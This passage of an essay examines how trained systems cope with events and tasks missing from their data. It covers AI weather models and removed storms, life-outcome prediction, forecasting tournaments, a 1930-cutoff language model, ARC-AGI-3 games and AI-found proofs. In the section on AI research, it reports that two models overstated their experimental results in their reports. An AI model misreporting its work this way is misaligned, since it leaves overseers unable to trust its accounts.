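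*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites simulations showing that cutting the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes only to about 15 days. If errors doubled steadily every five days, the same cut would add nearly 17 days.

Vonich and Hakim doubt that two weeks is the limit for weather forecasting. They took GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned from past weather, and adjusted the starting estimates of 732 forecasts until each forecast came as close as possible to what had actually happened. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and some skill remained after 30 days. But nobody can make these adjustments without knowing the outcome. When a different model started from the same adjusted estimates, its error fell by 21 per cent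 at best, so many of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In real forecasting, *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports less progress in forecasting weeks three and four than in forecasting average conditions two weeks ahead.

### Learning the weather from forty years of records

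For decades the best weather forecasts came from computers that solved the equations of physics for air, heat and moisture. Newer models learn from about 40 years of past weather. They predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state, then use that prediction to make the next one.

These models now lead on most measures. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones with ECMWF's leading physics-based system. The learned model was more accurate on 99.2 per cent of the combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time tested. Five days ahead, its average error in the position of a tropical cyclone was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the physics-based system. For cyclones, it gives at least a day of extra warning, about as much as operational forecasting had gained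 in the previous decade.

Scientists once thought it hopeless to forecast the weather from past records alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ years of data. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and predict whatever followed it. The atmosphere can vary in so many ways that a close match almost never turns up. A neural network doesn't need one, because it learns a general rule for how one state leads to the next, and storms in one region can improve its forecasts in another. The estimate covered only one method, and somebody later found a better one. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a complex system adequately could be wrong for the same reason wherever it relies on the failures of known methods.

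Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the models' success to what their data omit. They used a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables, standing for large weather patterns, interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained on the slow variables alone, sampled at wide intervals, predicted them about seven times as accurately as a network trained on everything at the finest intervals. The second network behaved more like the real system, including its rapid growth of small errors. The first had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors that come with them. The researchers found a similar pattern in the weather model Pangu-Weather. The version that predicts 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that predicts one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days.

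Leaving out most of a complex process can help a model predict the part people care about, but the model may still be a poor copy of the process. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained neural networks to run the weather backwards, and the networks predicted past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days. Physics-based simulations break down when run in reverse, because friction and the mixing of heat can't be undone.

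The learned models also depend on human knowledge of physics. Their main training data, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5, come from a physics-based model that meteorologists correct with observations. The learned models are strong evidence that networks can learn a chaotic system from recorded data, but those records already reflected a good deal of physical theory.

### Removing the strongest storms

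Some events are physically possible but so rare that no record contains one. Climate scientists call these "gray swans." In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created artificial gray swans by deleting storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model.

The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. The researchers made a training set that left out every moment between 1979 and 2015 when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms and about a quarter of the data. They also made three comparison sets and kept the full one. They trained five copies of the model on each of the five sets, then tested the copies on 20 later storms of about Category 5, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

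| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms removed everywhere | Storms barely passed 980 hectopascals |
| Category 3–5 storms removed from the North Atlantic only, or the Western Pacific only | Much better than with none at all, but worse than with everything |

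The second row shows that the failure didn't come from having less data. The model trained without strong storms predicted ordinary weather, weaker storms and the paths of strong storms as well as the others did, so its average scores didn't reveal the problem. When a forecast began during a storm already stronger than any in its training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken, and anyone relying on it would have prepared for a much milder storm.

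Its training data included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the model trained without that ocean's strong storms did about as well as the model trained on all the data.

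In April 2024 a storm dropped about 60 millimetres of rain around Dubai in 12 hours, nearly twice the area's maximum of 33 millimetres in the data used to train several weather models. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres. The training data included storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers conclude that the models had learned from those storms, and found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker ones.

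Physics-based models can forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models, because the equations for air and heat apply to a storm of any strength. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ECMWF's physics-based model still consistently beats leading AI models on such events. Since both kinds of model forecast the same events, the AI models do worse because of their data and how they learn from it, rather than because of the atmosphere itself.

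Better data can correct some forecasting errors. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, another Google DeepMind model, forecast storm positions more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based system for about 90 per cent of 41 storms from 2025. But it underestimated the storms' strongest winds, partly because weather data on a coarse grid blur them. WeatherNext Cyclones, which trained on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as weather data, predicted wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane model. The cyclone database is about 10 megabytes, while the weather data are 20 terabytes.

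Neither result shows how the models would perform on a storm stronger than any on record. Researchers could simulate such storms and train models on them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions until a weather model turned it towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Training on such storms would help only if the model that produced them is accurate in conditions nobody has observed.

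A Category 5 storm missing from the data is a known unknown, because meteorologists know that such storms exist and could describe a stronger one. A model that can't predict one therefore fails a fairly easy version of the sceptics' challenge. However, FourCastNet is an early model, and Sun's team tested only one kind of extreme.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Social scientists have no equations like those for the atmosphere. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which a group of social scientists ran in 2017. The data came from a long-running American study of children born around 2000, which interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and tested the children at home. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers the records of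 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each family. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, such as the child's school marks and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

The organisers scored each set of predictions with this formula:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everybody)

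Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and guessing the average gives an R² of about 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school marks and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is about 2.5 per cent smaller.

A simple formula with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome, such as school marks at age nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They all did badly on the same families, usually those whose outcomes were far from average, so a poor choice of method probably doesn't explain the errors.

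It leaves open whether the trouble was the data or the children's lives. Ian Lundberg, one of the organisers, went back with colleagues to interview 40 of the families, and in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) they combined the interviews with a way of dividing up the error. For families with identical records, it is:

expected squared error = (how much these families' outcomes vary) + (the gap between the model's prediction and their true average)²

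Data on more families would shrink the second term, because a model would have more examples from which to learn the average. It would not shrink the first, which only new kinds of information about each family can reduce. Some of that information exists but nobody asked for it, and some can't exist when the prediction is made because the event that changes the child's life hasn't happened yet. Lundberg and his colleagues conclude that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex methods and large datasets.

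Larger records do help predict some outcomes. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) used Danish registers that cover about six million people, with dated entries for health, education, work, income and address. Its model predicted early death better than existing methods. But this result can't be compared directly with the Challenge, because illnesses that shorten life often leave a trail in medical records, while an eviction several years away may have left no trail.

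The Challenge compared models only with other models, not with teachers or social workers who knew the families, so its results don't show whether people would have predicted better. Most parents would struggle to predict what marks their nine-year-old will get at 15, or whether they will lose a job before then.

### Forecasting world events

People and machines compete directly at forecasting news events. The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance to an event that happens scores 0.04, while one who gives it 20 per cent scores 0.64.

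For years the best human forecasters comfortably beat the best AI systems. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the forecasting site Metaculus matched a team of professionals against a team of the best AI systems in four successive quarters, ending in mid-2025. The professionals won every time, by the widest margin in the last quarter. In spring 2026, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still gave superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, a better Brier score than the best AI system on questions from prediction markets, 0.039 against 0.059. A forecaster would get these scores by always giving about 80 and 76 per cent, respectively, to whatever turned out to be true. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, published the comparison.

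In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions. In September AI systems took first, second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

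The evidence for parity on ForecastBench is weak in some places. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. On market questions, forecasters also receive the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price. An AI system may therefore need to do little more than stay close to the price to match people on these questions. ForecastBench's other questions, generated from sources such as economic and stock market data, don't have this problem, and many AI systems probably already beat the superforecasters on them.

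AI systems seem to win mostly by doing more research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes the company's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Because these systems look up current news as well as using their training data, their success is evidence about recorded data in the wider sense.

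AI systems seem to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think they are still behind the top superforecasters.

### Questions that nobody has asked

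Every question in these tournaments describes an event that somebody has already imagined. One question in the Metaculus Cup asked whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Whoever wrote it had already thought of the possibility, which is the step that matters most for unknown unknowns, and the forecasters only had to estimate its probability. Tournaments therefore test how well people forecast known unknowns, and forecasters could score very well in a year when no question covered the most important event.

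A tournament could test imagination by having people and AI systems list the important events they think possible in the coming year. Judges would later count how many of the year's biggest events appeared on each list. The lists would need a length limit, or an entrant could win by naming everything. Judges would also have to decide how closely a description must fit, since "a new disease" would cover the coronavirus pandemic without showing much foresight. People would miss many events too, so the useful result would be the difference between their lists and the machines'.

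### A model whose archive ends in 1930

Another approach is to train a model only on old text and test it on later events. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a language model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They then measured the probability the model assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The model assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930 than to earlier ones. The probabilities fell especially sharply in the 1950s and 1960s, then stayed roughly level.

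A 1930 model gives a headline about a satellite a low probability partly because the event was unforeseen and partly because the words were new or rarely appeared together. Its answers to questions are easier to interpret. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that the model rated a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world much like 1930, with steamships, railways and penny novels.

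That is poor foresight, but people in 1930 had little either. Seven years later, with Europe rearming, Keynes still saw no basis for putting a probability on a European war. A fairer question is whether the model can learn something new when shown it, as people did with the wheel. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on the old text a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, the 1930 model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly but steadily with more training.

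These results probably understate what a model could learn from old text. The model is small by current standards, and scanning errors spoil much of its training data. Some results may also overstate it, because modern material slipped into the archive and taught the model a little about the United Nations and the division of Germany. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built a series of models with successive cut-off dates to prevent such leaks in research that uses language models. A similar series of larger models would show whether foresight improves with scale. Levine and colleagues also want to know whether such a model could come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

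### How much prediction intelligence needs

Landgrebe and Smith's premise is that nobody can model a complex system adequately. They accept that a weather forecast captures some of the weather, so better forecasts don't refute this premise. But they call a model adequate if its errors don't matter for its purpose, and by that standard a five-day forecast is adequate for deciding whether to evacuate a city. The premise holds much better for predicting a child's life over six years. But people can't foresee that either, so Landgrebe and Smith face Simon's dilemma about what counts as coping. If people cope without an adequate model, a machine might too.

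People mostly handle complex processes by predicting a short way ahead and correcting themselves often. A teacher who can't predict a nine-year-old's marks at 15 can still notice this week that he has stopped following the lessons and try something else. Weather centres do the same when they start a new forecast from fresh observations every few hours. General intelligence needs this kind of short-range prediction and correction, and the sceptics' evidence about distant outcomes has little bearing on that ability.

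Correction comes too late when the first mistake is a disaster, so the test that removed storms from FourCastNet's training data should worry people who think data is enough. The model's forecasts were confidently wrong just when a city would have needed them. A human forecaster with the same gap in her records could still have used equations that physicists worked out without measuring such a storm. Those equations are in the archive too, in textbooks that FourCastNet never trained on. Language models have been trained on them, and could run a physics-based forecast when a storm goes beyond the record, provided that they recognised the need.

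## How trained systems perform on tasks and problems absent from their data

Sun's team knew that FourCastNet's training data contained no strong tropical storms because they had removed them. Nobody can do the same with a leading language model, which has trained on a large part of everything people have published. To test one on something new, researchers can write fresh tasks and keep them secret, or give it a problem that nobody has solved.

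### Puzzles with no stored answers

Chollet released the first ARC puzzles in 2019 together with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule, such as filling in every closed outline, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. Each puzzle comes with only a handful of examples, too few for ordinary statistical learning. The rules rely only on ideas people have without schooling, such as that an object stays in one piece when it moves. Official scores come from private puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private set scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them solved every puzzle.

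These precautions worked for about five years. The best entry in a 2020 contest scored about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and language models that answered at once did badly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, dates the improvement to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), adds that models without such reasoning still do poorly on the 2019 puzzles.

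In March 2025 the foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier set. The winning score in its yearly contest was 24 per cent in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the winning score as 91.25 per cent in the results of 4 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 95.8 per cent on ARC Prize's results table.

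The foundation no longer thinks that these scores measure general ability. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles will resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes that this has happened, by accident or design. Its test prompt gives the grids as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the colour code used in ARC puzzles. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material, though not necessarily the private puzzles.

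### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the rules are or what winning looks like.

Suppose the screen shows a small square, a striped patch and a bar. When the player presses a key, the square moves and the bar gets shorter. She may guess that the bar limits her moves and that the square has to reach the patch. If the square reaches the patch and nothing happens, she needs another guess, perhaps that the square's colour matters. Later levels combine what she learned in earlier ones.

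The foundation set up its own studio to design games that do not resemble existing ones, and banned letters, numbers and familiar pictures from them. It also checks the games against one another. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles. The official ranking excludes scores on the public games and any system prepared specially for the test.

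Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. A model's score for a level depends on how many moves it needed:

S = [ min(1.15, h/a) ]²

Here a is the number of moves the model made and h is the human baseline, the upper-median count among the people who completed that level. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that finishes only the first three, taking twice the baseline number of moves on each, scores 10 per cent.

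The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so a typical member of the public would score below 100 per cent. The foundation reports that humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two people in ten solved each one.

The foundation says that the games test whether an agent can deal with "unknown unknowns". They do so only in a limited sense, because the designers have worked out the rules in advance, even though those rules are new to the model, and the model has the information that each game has a fixed set of moves and a way to win. Mistakes in a game also lack the serious consequences they can have when driving on a motorway or eating an unidentified mushroom. The games are a good test of whether a system can generate its own data by acting and learn from a small amount of it.

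### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

All the leading models failed ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7, hardly different from the March scores. Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those in Faisal's account of the December results. All the scores are from the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

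| Release | Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| By March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

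ARC Prize's own table also lists a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November. The table does not specify the set-up, but Faisal attributes the score to the adapter, software that keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

Squaring efficiency makes the rise in scores look steeper than the underlying improvement. If a model finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 7.8 per cent would mean taking 3.6 times as many moves as the human baseline, 30.2 per cent would mean 1.8 times as many, and 62.7 per cent 1.3 times. The real scores also reflect unfinished levels, so these conversions are not exact.

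By September the comparison with people had reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so this is the kind of result that would count as evidence of intelligence under his definition, with two reservations. He considers a comparison fair only if both sides start with similar knowledge, and models start with far more than any person. The score also counts only moves, with no limit on how long the model can think between them. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $20 for each game they solved.

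### Better reasoning, similar games or better memory

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. The model translated games into algebra, wrote its own equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before. Astra reduced each game to a short list of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game. Neither model could have copied those rules from its training data, because the games were new. They could have learned algebra there, and applying known mathematics to a new problem is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

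The models may also have practised on similar problems. The same coverage of Opus 5 mentions results on The Witness, a 2016 puzzle video game, that suggest training on games of this kind. Such training would not be cheating, since a person who grew up playing puzzle games would also have an advantage, but it would make the test less different from the training data. Outsiders cannot measure that difference because companies do not publish their training data.

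Practice on ARC's earlier puzzles does not by itself carry over to ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and a DeepSeek model from October scores 78.1 and 5.81 per cent.

Memory made a large difference. In the standard set-up, a model keeps the notes it chooses to write but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on two features that its ordinary customers can use. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other condenses a long history so that it still fits in the model's context. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

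OpenAI reported a new score of 38.3 per cent for Sol and presented it as better than Opus 5's. The new score is about three times Sol's earlier 13.3 per cent on the public games and nearly five times its 7.8 per cent on the private ones. OpenAI said its scores had tripled, so the new score almost certainly comes from the easier public games and cannot show that Sol was ahead of Opus 5.

Chollet accepted the settings themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general features available to all customers. Allowing such features seems right when comparing models with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard set-up is fairer for ranking different companies' models against each other.

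The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter on and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning and the standard set-up. Astra can still work things out in the text it writes, so this does not mean that it plays without thinking. But it may need so little deliberation because it has had a lot of relevant practice, which makes it a little more likely that it was trained on similar games.

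Software written to help a model take the ARC-AGI-3 test, called a harness, can raise its score, which suggests how much of the intelligence may come from people. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for Opus 4.6 after studying a few public games. It raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general harness, which makes a model write its theory of the game as a program, test the program against every move so far, and use it to plan the next moves. Claude models released by July reached about 99 per cent with this harness, with no change to the models. The games were public, and the harness replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result.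 Even so, models that did very badly in the official ranking could evidently learn an unfamiliar game when somebody gave them a good method.

By September, Astra was working out rules and planning with them without that harness. The low scores in spring were therefore partly due to poor memory and the lack of a method, and engineers fixed both problems within months. This suggests that the first scores did not show a permanent limit on learning from data. ARC-AGI-3 is also weak evidence that data alone is enough, in the narrowest sense, because the agents had to gather the missing information by playing.

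### What contaminated tests can explain

Landgrebe and Smith give high scores little weight because they expect developers to learn to optimise for any test. One good example is SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to repair real faults in public software projects. For a while companies treated it as the main test of coding ability, but in February 2026 OpenAI said that it had lost its value, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. Seeing the problems in advance raises scores above a model's real ability, while faulty checks lower them, so the scores are hard to interpret.

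The objection holds for any test whose tasks, or similar ones, are public, and the ARC Prize Foundation accepts it for its own first two sets. It is weaker against ARC-AGI-3. The foundation admits a small risk that the games it uses to test commercial models could leak, because those models run on the companies' computers. It guards a second set of 55 games more tightly for its contest, where entries run without internet access. The winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. The Fields Model team finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Leaked answers are unlikely to explain those scores, but practice on home-made imitations is a likely explanation, since contestants are free to prepare.

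ARC-AGI-3 is also fairly close to the test that Landgrebe and Smith asked for when they predicted that machines would fail on sequences absent from their training material. The results matched their prediction in March but no longer did by November. They can answer that their argument never covered closed worlds with fixed rules, such as these games. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports the foundation's own warning that the games are a limited, closed test and that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence. But if the games don't test the open world, sceptics can no longer use the March failures as evidence about it.

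### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. No proofs existed before then, so the systems could not have learned them from their training data.

One open problem concerns the determinant and the permanent of a square of numbers. For a square of four numbers, a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger squares, both combine the same products, but the determinant subtracts half of them and the permanent adds them all. With 20 rows and 20 columns there are about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in fewer than 3,000 multiplications. No one has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists, a claim now written as VP ≠ VNP.

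Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports this proof and another from the same period, in which a system built on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon showed that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it. A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can cover two corners. Hugo Hadwiger posed the general question in 1957, two years after mathematicians had settled it for flat shapes. A second Gemini system translated the covering proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that the VP ≠ VNP proof also has a Lean version, as does a separate proof that OpenAI released.

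People contributed different amounts to these results. In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, describes about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, coordinated by a few mathematicians who did not act as subject experts. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had a much larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He supplied the first strategy and worked with Claude for about six weeks. Claude later contributed several surprising steps that the proof depended on. Independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that checks formal proofs, confirmed the proof.

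These proofs show that a system trained on human writing can do more than repeat or rearrange what people already know, unless "rearrange" covers everything that mathematicians do. Silver and Sutton's "echo chamber" does not describe a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis. But besides training these systems on human writing, their developers trained them by trial and error on tasks with verifiers, and the agents tried and discarded a great many ideas before reaching each proof.

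Mathematics is an unusual case of missing data. The training data lacked the new proofs that models have found, but it contained the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems needed to derive them, so a reader with enough time and skill could have found them without observing the world. The same isn't true of an untested molecule's effect on the liver. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that models can reason beyond their data, but not that they can do without observations.

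### Research that is harder to check

Models have done much worse at AI research. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could match a recent human-invented training method that they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not solve the task completely.

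*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used questions whose answers were not in the archive because the researchers working on them had not yet published. Agents did all the engineering on two such questions. The original researchers judged both results and rejected them.

These studies are small, with one method in the first and two questions in the second. They still allow a useful comparison, because GPT-5.6 Sol had also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI. The conjecture holds that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose loops that together run along every link exactly twice. So the same model could solve a famous open problem in mathematics but fall far short of an unpublicised idea about training neural networks.

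### Whether success follows the check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. The ARC Prize Foundation had made a similar point in its technical report. It thinks current systems can automate a field if the underlying model has good knowledge of the field and there is exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

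A proof checker gives an exact answer, and a game shows immediately whether a level is complete. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such signal, because experts have to judge whether a piece of research is convincing.

Epoch AI's task fits the explanation less neatly because it did have a score. An agent could measure the gain from its new method by training a model with it, but each training run took money and time, and a small gain could be chance. A proof checker can reject a thousand bad steps in the time one such experiment takes. The explanation works better if it specifies checks that are cheap, quick and exact. It then predicts poor results in drug trials and economic policy, where checks are slow.

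Computing power also differed, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the first difference. Port estimates that the Navier–Stokes proof took at least $10 million in resources, at least a thousand times what each model spent in Epoch AI's study. Perhaps 10,000 agents would also have found a good training method. The two differences may not be independent, since spending $10 million on attempts makes sense only when there is a way to identify the one that worked. A fair experiment would give the same model the same budget for both kinds of task, using problems it could not have seen.

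If the explanation is right, it also limits what we can infer from the proofs about people's other abilities. A doctor, manager or diplomat rarely gets quick, exact feedback. Amodei expects skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over to those that aren't. The models' performance on the ARC games, which nobody wrote for training, mildly supports this view, and the rejected papers count mildly against it.

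### Who poses the problem

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat argued in *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020) that AI succeeds on problems that people have put into a form a computer can solve. People choose the goal, what to measure and how to represent the situation, and the machine searches for the best answer within those choices. In his view, general intelligence also requires being able to find problems and invent new ways to represent them.

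The mutilated chessboard puzzle asks whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed. Trying arrangements one by one would take a very long time. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the task is impossible. The hard part is thinking of the colours, and a program already written to count them has very little left to work out.

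The record of 2026 partly supports him. Riemann, Valiant and Hadwiger posed their problems long before any machine could attempt them. According to Nakanune.ru, the Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov said after the November proofs that neural networks solve problems people have set but do not yet formulate scientific problems of their own. He added that nobody knows whether they can.

The part of the argument about representation has held up less well. Astra described the games in logical rules without being told to, using a shorthand nobody had supplied, and Claude found its unexpected steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without searching within a form that Alpöge had prepared. A long proof also requires posing hundreds of smaller questions, such as which intermediate statement would be worth proving, and in the Navier–Stokes work agents did nearly all of that. People's remaining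 role is mainly to choose the large question and judge that it matters.

Some people have the ability to pose a scientific problem that occupies others for decades, but most people never do this, and we don't call them unintelligent. If general intelligence is defined as the range of tasks that people do, Roitblat's objection applies to a small but important part of that range. The objection would be stronger if models turned out to be bad at everyday versions of the same skill, such as noticing that a customer has asked the wrong question.

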